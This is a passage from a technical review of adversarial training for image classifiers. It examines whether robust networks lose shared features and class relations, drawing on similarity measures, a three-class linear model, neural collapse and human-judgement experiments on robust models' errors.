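| Best checkpoint | 25.6 (47.8%) | 18.9 (38.7%) | 17.5 (31.3%) |
| Last epoch | 9.0 (42.5%) | 8.7 (34.1%) | 8.4 (28.1%) |

At a budget of 8/255, CAS averages 0.28 per pair of classes at the best checkpoint and 0.10 at the last. At larger budgets, the network relies less on shared features at the best checkpoint, and both CAS and robust accuracy fall less by the last. At 2/255, CAS hardly changes between the two checkpoints, and there is little robust overfitting.

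Wei and colleagues conclude that losing shared features is a key factor in robust overfitting, and support this with theorems about a simplified model. In the table, CAS and robust accuracy both fall after the best checkpoint, but CAS is not a reliable guide to robustness over the whole of training. For all three budgets, CAS is lower at the end than at epoch 10, while robust accuracy is higher.

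The late fall in CAS also occurred on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, with ℓ2 attacks, and in a small vision transformer. The score also fell when it was computed by matching each image with the most similar image of the other class instead of using class averages. When Wei and colleagues averaged over all pairs of images, the similarities stayed close to zero throughout training and were of no use.

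Wei and colleagues also used heat maps to see which parts of an image the network relied on. For one attacked image of a car, the best checkpoint used the whole car, including a wheel, while the last checkpoint used only the curved roof. The examples illustrate the idea well, but the researchers chose images that the best checkpoint got right and the last one got wrong. They acknowledge that many shared features, unlike a wheel, do not correspond to anything a person would recognise.

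The lowest score came from fast adversarial training, which saves time by using a single-step attack. This kind of training can fail suddenly, leaving a network that resists the single-step attack but almost no stronger attacks. After such a failure, robust accuracy was close to zero and CAS was 2.1.

It is less clear that this network had forgotten its shared features. CAS uses attacked images, and a successful attack changes their features. *Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective* (2023) finds that the features of attacked and unchanged images are similar in robust networks but very different in standard ones. A network that has lost its robustness may therefore get a low CAS partly because the attack changed the features. Scoring the same network on unchanged images would show how much of the fall in CAS comes from the attack.

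### Was there a structure to destroy?

Measured by CAS, adversarial training first strengthens the use of shared features, and the later loss is mostly of sharing that adversarial training itself had built up. Wei and colleagues measured CAS at epochs 50, 100, 150 and 200 of standard training and found little change, especially towards the end. The scores were also much lower than those of robust networks, which were generally above 20. These results do not fit easily with the claim that adversarial training erases class relations, because that claim assumes that standard training creates them.

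The comparison has two weaknesses. First, Wei and colleagues scored the robust networks on attacked images but the standard networks on unchanged ones, because standard networks have almost no robustness. Second, the typical value above 20 comes from the robust network near its best checkpoint. By the end of training, after 200 epochs, its CAS was 9.0, so it may then rely on shared features little more than a standard network does.

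A standard network with a low CAS can still represent relations between classes. Ozbulak and colleagues found that attacks on standard ImageNet networks usually changed the prediction to a similar class, so these networks must represent similarity. They may do so with features that an attack can easily reverse, or in ways that averaging over a whole class hides.

### Equal spacing late in training

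Long training can remove class relations from the class centres even without attacks. Once a standard network classifies every training image correctly, further training tends to produce neural collapse. The features of each class move towards the class centre, and the centres spread out until every pair is equally far apart. With K classes and the overall average subtracted, the cosine between any two centres approaches −1/(K−1), which for ten classes is −1/9, or an angle of about 96°. The cat centre is then as far from the dog centre as from the truck centre. *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability* (2026) describes the result as a decision structure with no systematic bias towards particular confusions.

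Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, tested whether neural collapse also happens in adversarial training. They trained two kinds of network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 400 epochs, until the robust networks classified every training image correctly even under attack. Ordinary adversarial training produced neural collapse. The class centres of unchanged and attacked training images formed the same evenly spaced pattern, although the attacked images were more scattered around their centres.

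Equal spacing fits well with the late fall in CAS. Suppose each of ten classes has one feature of its own, equal to 1 for that class and 0 for the others. Subtracting the overall average of 0.1 from each feature makes the cosine between any two class centres −0.1/0.9, or −1/9, as in neural collapse. No two classes share a feature, so CAS is zero. Networks can also reach equal spacing with features that several classes share, so neural collapse does not guarantee a low CAS. But a network that drops its shared features moves towards the pattern of one feature per class.

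Su and colleagues drove both terms of the TRADES loss towards zero, but the class centres did not become evenly spaced, and the features were roughly ten times further from collapse than with ordinary adversarial training. A network can therefore be robust without neural collapse. TRADES also had lower topology scores than ordinary adversarial training on unchanged CIFAR-100 images. This fits the lack of collapse, because an image is more likely to have neighbours from other classes when the features of each class are more scattered.

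*The Easy Path to Robustness* (2025) gives another sign of this scatter. In a standard ResNet-18, 12 independent directions accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's 512 features, compared with 143 in an adversarially trained one. The count does not show whether the additional directions describe relations between classes or just differences between images of the same class.

Neural collapse concerns training images. Su and colleagues found that it did not occur on test images after standard training, and was even further from occurring after adversarial training. Researchers count errors on test images, and a network with evenly spaced centres for its training images could still place a new image of a cat between the cat and dog centres.

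After an untargeted attack on a collapsed standard network, an image's features usually pointed in nearly the same direction as the centre of the wrong class. Su and colleagues also ran targeted attacks that pushed each class towards the next one in the list, regardless of similarity, and every attack succeeded. In a standard network at this stage, a distant class is evidently no harder for an attack to reach than a similar one, as in the targeted attacks of Kumano and colleagues.

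The damage happens mainly in the later layers. In the early layers of a standard network, attacked and unchanged images were about equally clustered by class. Choosing the nearest class centre in those layers gave the right label for about 40% of attacked images, although the full network misclassified them all. This shows only that the early layers keep some class information, because the attack targeted the network's final output, not the nearest-centre rule.

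### Comparing the measures

The measures differ in what they compare, and only some of them depend on which classes are similar.

| Measure | What it compares | Images | Separates cat–dog from cat–truck? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template correlation (Bai and colleagues) | Weights of the linearised network | None | Yes |
| Distance between centres (Bai and colleagues) | Average features of each class | Not attacked | Yes |
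| Topology score (Mi and colleagues) | Labels of neighbouring images | Unchanged or attacked | No |
| CAS (Wei and colleagues) | Features that each class relies on | Attacked, for robust networks | Only in the full matrix |
| Neural collapse (Su and colleagues) | Spread and spacing of each class | Unchanged and attacked | Only whether all pairs are equal |

Results in this area can depend on how similarity is measured. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) compares whole networks instead of classes. It cites earlier findings that similarity results depend strongly on the measure, but most of the measures in its own experiments agreed.

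Bai and colleagues provide the most direct evidence, because they compare similar and distant classes in standard and robust networks. Their results contradict the idea that adversarial training erases the broad division between animals and vehicles. The results provide much less evidence about finer relations, where the topology score and the experiments of Terzi and colleagues suggest a loss.

The studies also stopped training at different points. Mi and colleagues trained the networks in the table above for 100 epochs, first cutting the learning rate at epoch 75, so low scores can appear without the long overfitting that Wei and colleagues describe. Bai and colleagues also first cut the learning rate at epoch 75, but trained until epoch 200. If their matrices come from the end of training, the division between animals and vehicles lasts well into the period when CAS falls. This is possible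 because the last layer can rely less on wheels while the rest of the network still detects them.

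## Explanations for the loss of shared features

There are three main explanations for why adversarial training might weaken the relations between classes. The training loss may penalise features that classes share, the non-robust features that training suppresses may have carried part of the similarity between classes, or training may pull the features of unchanged images towards those of attacked ones. Each explanation has some support, but the evidence mostly concerns accuracy, not which wrong classes the models predict.

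A competing explanation is that robust models rely on coarse, visible features. If so, they should first lose fine distinctions, such as between cat and dog, and keep broad ones, such as between animal and vehicle.

### A model with three classes

Wei and colleagues claim that the loss penalises shared features, and they support this with three theorems about a small linear classifier. The classifier has three classes, here called cat, dog and truck. Each class has one feature of its own, and each pair of classes shares one. The table gives the average value of each feature.

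| Class | Cat only | Dog only | Truck only | Cat–dog | Cat–truck | Dog–truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | μ | 0 | 0 | μ | μ | 0 |
| Dog | 0 | μ | 0 | μ | 0 | μ |
| Truck | 0 | 0 | μ | 0 | μ | μ |

Features with a mean of μ vary independently from image to image, following a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The other features are always zero on unchanged images.

The classifier gives weight w₁ to a class's own feature and w₂ to each of its two shared features. For an image of a cat, write e for the cat-only feature, s_d for the one shared with dogs and s_t for the one shared with trucks. The cat logit leads the other two by

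$$z_{cat} - z_{dog} = w_1 e + w_2 s_t, \qquad z_{cat} - z_{truck} = w_1 e + w_2 s_d$$

The feature shared by cats and dogs adds the same amount to both logits, so it helps to separate cats from trucks but not from dogs.

An attacker can change each feature by up to ε. The most damaging attack lowers the three features that a cat has and raises the three that it lacks. This subtracts 2ε from both e and the shared feature in each lead, so the lead over dog becomes w₁(e − 2ε) + w₂(s_t − 2ε).

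The loss in this model depends only on the closest wrong class, which is the one with the smaller lead. That lead contains whichever of s_d and s_t is smaller. The smaller of two independent normal variables has an average of μ − σ/√π, or about μ − 0.56σ. With a penalty λ on large weights, the average loss is therefore

$$L = -w_1(\mu - 2\epsilon) - w_2\left(\mu - \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi}} - 2\epsilon\right) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\left(w_1^2 + w_2^2\right)$$

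Setting the derivative for each weight to zero, and not allowing negative weights, gives

$$w_1 = \frac{\mu - 2\epsilon}{\lambda}, \qquad w_2 = \max\left(0, \; \frac{\mu - \sigma/\sqrt{\pi} - 2\epsilon}{\lambda}\right)$$

By Theorem 1, the weight on shared features falls to zero once ε passes a threshold, while the weight on a class's own feature stays positive up to ε = μ/2. With μ = σ = 1, the threshold is about 0.218. Here ε limits changes to features, so it is not comparable with a pixel budget such as 8/255.

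| ε | λw₁ (own feature) | λw₂ (shared features) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| 0.218 | 0.56 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.40 | 0 |

The attack reduces both weights by the same amount. The weight on shared features reaches zero first because it starts lower, and it starts lower because the loss depends on the weaker of the two. If the features did not vary (σ = 0), the two weights would be equal at every attack budget.

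Wei and colleagues also hypothesise that shared and class-specific features both lower the loss early in training. Later, they suggest, shared features hinder further reduction because they raise the logits of wrong classes, so the network shifts to class-specific features and memorises training images. The three-class model does not reproduce this sequence. If gradient descent starts with both weights at zero and takes small steps, w₂ rises steadily to its final value and never falls.

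As the model predicts, networks trained with larger budgets used fewer shared features when measured. But the model also gives shared features the most weight when there is no attack, whereas standard networks scored lower than robust ones on the same measure. This may be because the model leaves out non-robust features, which a standard network can use instead. The model is therefore better suited to comparing robust networks with each other than with standard ones.

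### Whether shared features help under attack

Theorem 2 concerns the chance that an attacked image of a cat still gets a higher cat logit than one particular rival, such as dog. As w₂ rises from 0 to w₁, this chance always increases:

$$P(z_{cat} > z_{dog}) = \Phi\left(\frac{(\mu - 2\epsilon)(w_1 + w_2)}{\sigma\sqrt{w_1^2 + w_2^2}}\right)$$

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. (The published proof uses twice this variance, which does not change the direction of the result.) The chance increases because the classifier now uses two independent pieces of evidence, whose random variations partly cancel out.

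Wei and colleagues conclude from this that shared features help robust classification, but in their proof they compare the correct class with only one other class at a time. The classifier labels the cat correctly only if the cat logit is higher than both the dog and truck logits. The next table compares the two probabilities for μ = σ = 1.

| Shared weight | Above dog, ε = 0.1 | Above both, ε = 0.1 | Above dog, ε = 0.3 | Above both, ε = 0.3 |
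|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₂ = 0 | 78.8% | 78.8% | 65.5% | 65.5% |
| w₂ = w₁/2 | 85.8% | 80.2% | 70.4% | 61.6% |
| w₂ = w₁ | 87.1% | 78.9% | 71.4% | 57.4% |

At ε = 0.1, a moderate shared weight raises accuracy slightly. At ε = 0.3, any of the shared weights in the table lowers accuracy, because the weaker shared feature has the wrong sign on average (1 − 0.56 − 0.6 = −0.16). A small shared weight starts to reduce accuracy at exactly the budget where training sets it to zero. The model therefore shows why training might drop shared features, but not that dropping them makes the classifier less robust.

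### The effect of smoothed labels

Label smoothing moves a fraction β of the target probability from the true class to the others. In the model, Wei and colleagues represent this by multiplying the original loss by 1 − β and adding a reward for higher wrong-class logits. The shared weight becomes

$$w_2 = \max\left(0, \; \frac{\mu - (1-\beta)(2\epsilon + \sigma/\sqrt{\pi})}{\lambda}\right)$$

By Theorem 3, a classifier trained with the new loss keeps its shared features up to a larger perturbation budget. With μ = σ = 1, the threshold rises from 0.218 to 0.273 for β = 0.1 and to 0.343 for β = 0.2. This follows almost directly from the loss, because it rewards higher logits for wrong classes and shared features raise those logits.

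Keeping the shared features does not always help in this model either. With β = 0.2 and ε = 0.3, training gives them a small positive weight, and accuracy under attack falls from 65.5% to 64.3%. If smoothed labels make real networks more robust, these equations do not fully explain why.

### Equal similarity between all classes

In this model, a cat is as similar to a truck as to a dog. Wrong answers for a cat therefore split evenly between the two on average, whether the shared weight is large or zero. Wei and colleagues extend the model to more features, but keep the three classes and the symmetry between them. Their theorems can explain why a network loses shared features, but not why its errors would move from similar classes to distant ones.

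Suppose instead that only cats and dogs share a feature, such as fur. In an image of a cat, fur raises the cat and dog scores equally, so it increases cat's lead over truck but not over dog. The loss depends only on the smaller lead, usually the one over dog, so fur barely reduces it. Fur can even raise the loss, because an attacker can add it to an image of a truck. Training therefore gives fur no weight, and trucks become as easy to confuse with cats as dogs are.

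This version does produce semantic errors, but with μ = σ = 1 it also drops fur when ε = 0, so the result is not specific to adversarial training. The result also depends on a loss that includes only the closest wrong class. Cross-entropy, which most real networks use, includes every wrong class, so using fur would reduce the loss by lowering the probability of truck. A convincing explanation of semantic errors would need both unequal similarities and a more realistic loss.

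### Similarity carried by non-robust features

Abreu and colleagues proposed the non-robust-feature hypothesis, and their method worked only when the network could use non-robust features. For example, several kinds of animal could share a faint texture that is rare in vehicles. A network that stopped using this texture would lose evidence that cats and dogs belong together.

Non-robust features might reflect similarity between classes after standard training alone. Alternatively, they might do so only because of the first stage of the new method, which uses attacks aimed at similar classes. Only the first possibility could explain why a standard model makes milder errors than a robust one.

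Some non-robust features seem to be parts of visible patterns. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* distinguishes features that respond to unrelated quirks of a dataset from features that respond to small parts of visible patterns, such as a cat's whiskers or a dog's nose. To test whether the second kind exists, the researchers used the relabelling method of Ilyas and colleagues to train a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 images in which mainly non-robust features predicted the labels. They then tested it on images rebuilt from the features of robust models, so that only robust features were useful.

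Accuracy was between 21% and 23%, but it should have been about 10%, or chance, if the two kinds of feature were unrelated. As a control, the researchers trained another network on images where each class always received the same wrong label, so that relying on robust features would lower accuracy. That network still scored between 11% and 14%. On a set of nine ImageNet classes, where chance is 11%, the control scored between 22% and 25%.

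This makes the hypothesis more plausible, since cats and dogs both have whiskers. But these are measures of accuracy, and a feature can identify cats without showing that they resemble dogs.

In *Do Counterfactual Examples Complicate Adversarial Training?* (2024), Yeats, Darwin and colleagues used a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise, to make small changes to CIFAR-10 and SVHN images. Unlike adversarial perturbations, these changes altered what the images showed, and so changed the correct label. Standard classifiers usually recognised the new class, but robust models were more likely to keep the original label, especially those trained with larger perturbation budgets.

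Robust models were also more likely to misclassify an unchanged training image if a small change could turn it into an image of another class. Yeats and colleagues conclude that non-robust and meaningful features overlap considerably, so a model trained to ignore small perturbations also ignores some meaningful changes. They tested only one classifier architecture and did not compare changes towards similar classes with changes towards distant ones.

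*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* provides evidence against the hypothesis. The study trained networks on images containing only robust or only non-robust features, using both labelled training and self-supervised methods, which learn without labels. On Tiny ImageNet, non-robust features preserved 65% of the accuracy obtained with ordinary images under labelled training, but only 7% under contrastive learning, a self-supervised method that trains a network to recognise altered versions of the same image. Robust features preserved 88% and 78%, respectively.

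If non-robust features reflected general similarities between objects, they should be useful for more than one kind of training. These results suggest they are closer to shortcuts for predicting labels. But several classes could share a shortcut, so the results weaken the hypothesis without ruling it out.

Non-robust features are also informative outside everyday photographs. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) trained networks on relabelled medical images. One network identified tissue types with 59% accuracy, compared with 11% for guessing. On images with added noise, blur or other damage, most of these networks did only slightly better than chance.

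Such damage may also have removed the non-robust features that kept the standard model's errors mild in the study by Abreu and colleagues. This could explain why that model lost its advantage over the robust one on heavily damaged images. Neither study tested this directly.

### How to test the non-robust-feature hypothesis

The relabelling method could directly test whether non-robust features carry information about class relations. A researcher could train a network on CIFAR-100 images that contain useful non-robust features but no useful robust ones, then measure the share of its errors on ordinary test images that stay within the right superclass. A share well above the 4% expected by chance would suggest that non-robust features do carry this information.

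The random relabelling needs a check, because some robust features may still correlate slightly with the new labels. A stricter version could move every class to a different superclass, for example by relabelling all maples as sharks and all oaks as buses. Robust features would then mostly push errors out of the right superclass, so any excess of errors within it would be hard to attribute to them.

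Abreu and colleagues did not try another control that would separate the two versions of the hypothesis, which is to add their last stage, on unchanged images, to ordinary adversarial training. If that also produced mild errors, non-robust features would probably reflect similarity even without the targeted attacks. If mild errors appeared only with the targeted attacks, the first stage must have arranged the features.

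### Pulling unchanged images towards attacked ones

Mi and colleagues attribute the loss of structure to how the network resists attacks. It has to bring the features of an attacked image and its unchanged version closer together, and if both move, the features of the unchanged image move away from those of its class.

They present this as an intuition, but one of their experiments supports it. Their method trains a standard model alongside the robust one, as a reference for how unchanged images should be arranged. When adversarial training could also alter the reference model, accuracy on unchanged CIFAR-100 images was 62.1%, compared with 66.4% when it could not.

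*Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (2020) found that a full PGD attack mixed the features of different classes in a middle layer. The features mixed much less when the attack stopped as soon as the predicted label changed. This suggests that very strong training attacks could cause more pulling than weaker ones.

Waseda, Chang and Echizen (2024), in *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off*, tested the two directions of movement separately. They trained networks with a loss that includes the distance between the features of an unchanged image, z, and those of its attacked version, z′. This distance can be split into two equal parts:

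$$D(z', z) = \frac{1}{2}\left[D(z', \mathrm{sg}(z)) + D(\mathrm{sg}(z'), z)\right]$$

The symbol sg, for "stop gradient", means that training treats the features inside it as fixed. The first part moves only the attacked image's features towards those of the unchanged image. The second moves only the unchanged image's features towards those of the attacked image, and Mi and colleagues blame this movement.

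Minimising the second part alone conflicted strongly with classification, because changes to the network that reduced the distance tended to increase the classification loss. Minimising the first part alone reduced the conflict. With both parts, reducing the two losses required conflicting changes to over 40% of the network's parameters.

Removing the harmful direction reliably improved accuracy only when the network also used separate batch normalisation for attacked and unchanged images, because the two have different statistics. The table shows accuracy on unchanged images.

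| Dataset and network | Shared normalisation, both directions | Shared, attacked features only | Separate normalisation, both directions | Separate, attacked features only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 82.9% | 82.5% | 84.4% | 85.5% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | 86.3% | 86.6% | 87.1% | 88.3% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 60.2% | 61.6% | 62.4% | 67.0% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-34-10 | 61.7% | 61.8% | 62.7% | 67.9% |

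With separate normalisation, stopping the pull on unchanged images raised accuracy by about one point on CIFAR-10 and about five on CIFAR-100. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose in three of the four cases and fell by 0.2 points in the fourth. This is good evidence that the pull reduces accuracy, at least in methods that explicitly compare the two versions of an image. Waseda and colleagues report the same conflict in TRADES. Ordinary adversarial training, as defined by Mądry and colleagues, uses only attacked images, so any pull there is indirect.

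Whether this pull causes semantic errors depends on where the attacks move the features. Suppose again that a feature averages 0 for cats, 4 for dogs and 20 for trucks. If an attack moves a cat image from 0 to 4 and training makes the original and attacked images meet halfway, both end up at 2, which is hard to tell from a dog but still far from a truck. If the attack moves the cat image to 20, both end up at 10, which is halfway to the trucks and closer to the dogs than to the other cats.

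Tian and colleagues found that untargeted attacks on robust models rarely move the prediction to another superclass, so the pull towards wrong classes should mostly blur similar classes. This could explain a loss of accuracy and fine detail, but it would produce semantic errors mainly if attacks often reached distant classes during training. Recording which wrong classes the training attacks reach, and how far the unchanged images then move towards them, would show how often this happens.

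### Coarse features and fine distinctions

According to the coarse-feature account, adversarial training leaves the network relying on outlines and other large patterns because small perturbations can't easily change them. An attacker can alter a faint texture within the usual perturbation limit, but can hardly turn the outline of a cat into that of a truck. If the account is right, the network should still separate animals from vehicles but have trouble telling apart animals of similar shape.

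Tests with altered photographs support the first step. *What Do Adversarially Robust Models Look At?* (2019) compared robust and standard ImageNet models on images after repeated median filtering, which removes weak edges and fine texture but keeps strong edges. The robust models did better than the standard ones as the filtering increased. They lacked this advantage with Gaussian blur, which softens all edges, so the researchers conclude that robust models rely more on strong edges such as silhouettes.

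*Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019) describes an experiment in which researchers gradually changed one image until its features matched those of another. With a standard model, the changed image could still look much like the original, but with a robust model it came to look like the image whose features it matched. Two images that look very different are therefore unlikely to have nearly the same features in a robust model, which should help keep the features of cats distinct from those of trucks.

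Terzi and colleagues suggest why adversarial training does the most harm to distinctions between similar classes. In a small example with three classes of points, it flattened the boundaries between classes as the perturbation budget grew. If similar classes need more complicated boundaries than dissimilar ones, flattening will harm the distinction between cats and dogs more than the one between cats and trucks. Their experiments on pairs of CIFAR-10 classes fit this explanation.

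Terzi and colleagues point out that the usual perturbation budgets are much smaller than the distance between any two images in the dataset. This is evidence against a simpler explanation, that the permitted perturbations of a cat and a dog overlap, so no classifier could label both correctly. Overlap can still arise in verifiable training, a related method that aims to prove that no permitted perturbation changes the label. *Adaptive Verifiable Training Using Pairwise Class Similarity* (2020) attributes confusion between similar classes to overlapping estimates of the regions around their images, so the problem there comes from the estimates and not necessarily from the images themselves.

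The findings of Yeats and colleagues also fit the coarse-feature account, since a robust model that ignores small meaningful changes should have trouble distinguishing classes that differ only in small ways. Some features are both non-robust and meaningful, and the ones that were lost may therefore have been features shared by cats and dogs or features that distinguish them.

CIFAR-100 is harder to explain this way. Based on the accuracies that Ma and colleagues report for unchanged images, the robust model made 14.6 more errors per 100 images than the standard one, including 12.8 more outside the right superclass. Errors outside the right superclass therefore made up about 88% of the net increase, not far below the 96% expected if the additional errors were random. If broad distinctions had survived almost intact, most of the increase should have been within superclasses.

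Part of the explanation may be that classes in the same CIFAR-100 superclass do not always have similar shapes. Household electrical devices, for example, include both clocks and keyboards, so a network that recognised only coarse outlines would be unlikely to group them. If so, the share of additional errors that stay within the superclass should be much higher for superclasses whose members look alike, such as trees.

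Reliance on coarse features can also be a weakness. *Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities* (Dunn, Hanu and colleagues, 2020) tested classifiers on images altered by adjusting the layers of the network that generated them. Changes to earlier layers affected coarser features, and adversarial training made classifiers less robust to these coarse changes. A robust model may therefore keep animals and vehicles apart under small pixel perturbations, but have little other evidence to use when an object's overall shape is unusual.

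## Whether people would make the same errors

Human judgement is the most direct test of whether an error is sensible because, unlike superclass counts and WordNet distances, it can take the image itself into account. When researchers designed images to make robust and standard models disagree, people tended to agree with the robust models. But robust models still disagree with people about many images that people label consistently. Some of the robust models' errors under attack are reasonable, because the attack has changed what the image shows.

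### Images that split two robust models

In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated images on which two robust ImageNet models disagree, then asked people what they saw. They used two convolutional networks (ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L) and two transformers (ViT-B and Swin-L), all adversarially trained with ε = 4/255. The classes were four animals (indigo bird, tailed frog, golden retriever and lion) and four vehicles (container ship, garbage truck, race car and military plane).

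For each image, they picked two models, f and g, and gave each a different target class, A and B. BigGAN, a network that generates pictures, turned 130 numbers into an image. Of these numbers, 128 controlled the details and two controlled the mix of A and B. An evolutionary search then adjusted the numbers to minimise

$$L = -\log f(A \mid x) - \log g(B \mid x)$$

This loss is close to zero only if f is almost certain of A and g is almost certain of B. Searching through BigGAN, instead of directly changing pixels, produced images with object-like shapes, which people could label. Six pairs of models and 56 ordered pairs of classes, with three images for each combination, gave 1,008 images.

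Sixty people each judged 168 images, and each image received ten judgements. They chose between A and B and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing. The table shows how often different predictions matched one person's choice.

| Prediction | Images | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| One of the four models | Made to set it against another model | 48.6–51.3% |
| Majority of the other nine people | Same images | 85.0–86.8% |
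| One of the four models | Made from pairs of the other three | 64.6–72.0% |
| 17 further robust models | All | 67.3% on average |
| Another person | All | 81.3% on average |

Ambiguous images do not explain the low agreement in the first row. Even when all ten people chose the same class, the four models matched them only 45.3% to 54.5% of the time. When people said they were certain, the models matched 48.0% to 52.6% of their choices, while the majority choice of the other people matched about 93%.

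Agreement was slightly higher on a measure that also used confidence. This measure runs from −1 to 1, where zero means no relation. ConvNeXt-L scored 0.15 and ResNet-101 scored 0.10, but the two transformers' scores were not clearly different from zero.

### What selecting for disagreement does

The design largely guarantees the 50% figure, so it is not evidence of guessing. Each image is made so that two models classify it differently, and each human choice matches exactly one of them. The two agreement rates for a pair therefore add up to 100%, and the average over all four models has to be about 50%, however well the models match people on other images.

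Suppose three models each match people on 90 of 100 two-choice images, with unrelated errors. Models A and B will disagree on about 18 images, and each will match people on about nine of these. A test using only those 18 images would therefore show A and B each matching people 50% of the time. Model C, which was not used to choose the images, would still match people on about 16 of the 18.

All four models scored close to 50%, which the design did not guarantee. When Reznik and colleagues simulated people whose choices followed one model's preferences, that model scored 85.5% to 87.9% on the images made to split it from others, which would leave the remaining three averaging about 38%. In the real experiment, no model did clearly better than its opponents, so none of the four had category boundaries much closer to people's than the rest.

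The 17 further models give a better idea of the general gap between models and people, because the researchers did not use them to make or select the images. Their agreement ranged from 60.7% to 73.2%, below the 81.3% agreement between people. If errors were unrelated, as in the example, selection would not have lowered the models' figures. But robust models may share weaknesses, and the researchers chose images on which robust models disagreed, without also selecting for disagreement between people. This biases the comparison somewhat against the models.

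Reznik and colleagues tested no standard models, so their results cannot show whether adversarial training made the models more or less like people. Among the 17 models, those with higher robust accuracy did not match people significantly more or less often.

The experiment is relevant to semantic errors because 32 of its 56 ordered class pairs, covering 576 of the images, combine an animal with a vehicle. Whichever of the two classes people saw in these images, one robust model preferred a class from the wrong superclass. These preferences were often strong. For the most disputed image of each combination, the average probability of a model's target class was 0.99 when only the two classes were considered. Robust models can therefore make confident semantic errors, at least on images generated by a deliberate search. The experiment does not show how often they make such errors on photographs.

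### Robust models against standard ones

An earlier experiment did include both kinds of model. In *Controversial stimuli*, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019) started from random noise and changed the pixels until one CIFAR-10 model detected, for example, a cat and another detected a horse. They made 20 images for each of 21 pairs of models, then made a second set the same way. Thirty people saw each set, along with 60 ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, and rated how likely each of the ten classes was to be present.

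The last two columns give the average correlation between the models' ratings and people's. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of ratings rise and fall together perfectly.

| Model | Training | Test error | Made-up images | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Standard, first on ImageNet | 4.4% | 0.17 | 0.89 |
| Wide-ResNet | Standard | 6.2% | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| Predictive coding network | Standard | 6.7% | 0.21 | 0.81 |
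| ResNet-50 | Adversarial, ℓ∞ | 13.0% | 0.34 | 0.70 |
| ResNet-50 | Adversarial, ℓ2 | 18.4% | 0.34 | 0.62 |
| Joint energy model | Learns to classify images and model their distribution | 9.7% | 0.35 | 0.83 |

On the synthetic images, the robust models predicted people's ratings better than the standard models did. When a robust model and a standard one classified an image differently, people tended to see the robust model's class. Images made so that two standard models would disagree usually looked like nothing in particular to people.

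On photographs, the order was reversed, probably because robust models make more errors there and people make few. Similarly, on unchanged CIFAR-100 images, Abreu and colleagues' standard models made milder errors than their robust ones. Robust models therefore seem closer than standard models to human judgement on strange images, but further from it on ordinary ones.

Both robust models in the comparison were ResNet-50 networks and none of the standard models were, so architecture may explain part of the difference. Golan and colleagues also told participants that every image contained hints of at least one class and offered a bonus for spotting objects that were hard to recognise, so people may have reported faint shapes they would normally ignore.

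In a similar experiment with handwritten digits, a robust model trained with ℓ∞ attacks did no better than four standard models. Its correlation on made-up images was 0.46, compared with 0.43 to 0.50 for the standard models. Only the model trained with ℓ2 attacks did better, at 0.57.

The joint energy model, which was not adversarially trained, did about as well as the robust models on made-up images and better on photographs. Learning what images of each class look like may therefore be another way to get more human-like judgements. Reznik and colleagues suggest this approach as a possibility for ImageNet, where adversarial training sets no target for images far from any training photograph.

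### When an attack changes what the picture shows

An attack on a standard model usually adds what looks like faint noise, while an attack on a robust model can add recognisable parts of another class. This is because the gradients that PGD uses differ between the two models. Tsipras, Santurkar and others found that a standard model's gradients look like noise when shown as a picture, whereas a robust model's gradients follow features that people recognise, such as the outline of the object. *Semantics-Preserving Adversarial Training* (Lee, Lee and Lee, 2020) builds on this finding. Researchers call the robust model's gradients perceptually aligned.

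If the gradient that makes the model less likely to classify an image as a ship is also shaped like a wing, the attack will add a wing to the image. The same effect explains the wheels that appeared on ships in Abreu and Paiton's experiments.

Lee and colleagues show examples from an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model at three perturbation budgets. At ε = 32/255, the pictures change class completely, with a ship becoming an aeroplane, a horse becoming a frog and a car becoming a ship. At 16/255 many are ambiguous, and at the usual 8/255 the original object is still recognisable but sometimes mixed with parts of another. All five examples change one animal into another or one vehicle into another, as most errors of robust models do, but five hand-picked images are weak evidence.

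Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, counted how often this happens at 8/255. Their best CIFAR-10 classifier labelled 73.7% of test images correctly under AutoAttack. Three people and GPT-4, a general-purpose AI model, labelled the 2,629 attacked images that the classifier got wrong. The researchers called an image valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence.

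| Type of image | Number | Share of the model's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Valid: still fits the original label | 1,902 | 72% |
| Deceptive: most people make the same error as the model | About 284 | 11% |
| Ambiguous: no clear object | About 443 | 17% |

People would therefore make about one in nine of the model's errors too, and counting these as failures makes the model look less sensible than it is. But people could still recognise the original object in most cases, so most errors at this budget do not happen because the attack changed what the picture shows. The rule for valid images is also generous, since an image could count as valid even if two of the four raters got it wrong.

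The three raters were all members of the research team, and they are too few to represent human judgement in general. Bartoldson and colleagues do not report how many of the errors on valid images confused an animal with a vehicle. A useful next step would be to remove the deceptive and ambiguous images, then measure how severe the remaining errors are.

This problem affects comparisons between robust and standard models, because each model is tested on images altered to fool that model. Bartoldson and colleagues cite Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, who found that perturbations made against a robust network fool people more easily than those made against a standard one. A robust model's distant error may therefore be the correct label for the altered picture, while a standard model's error on a picture that has hardly changed is still wrong.

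### Training on changed pictures

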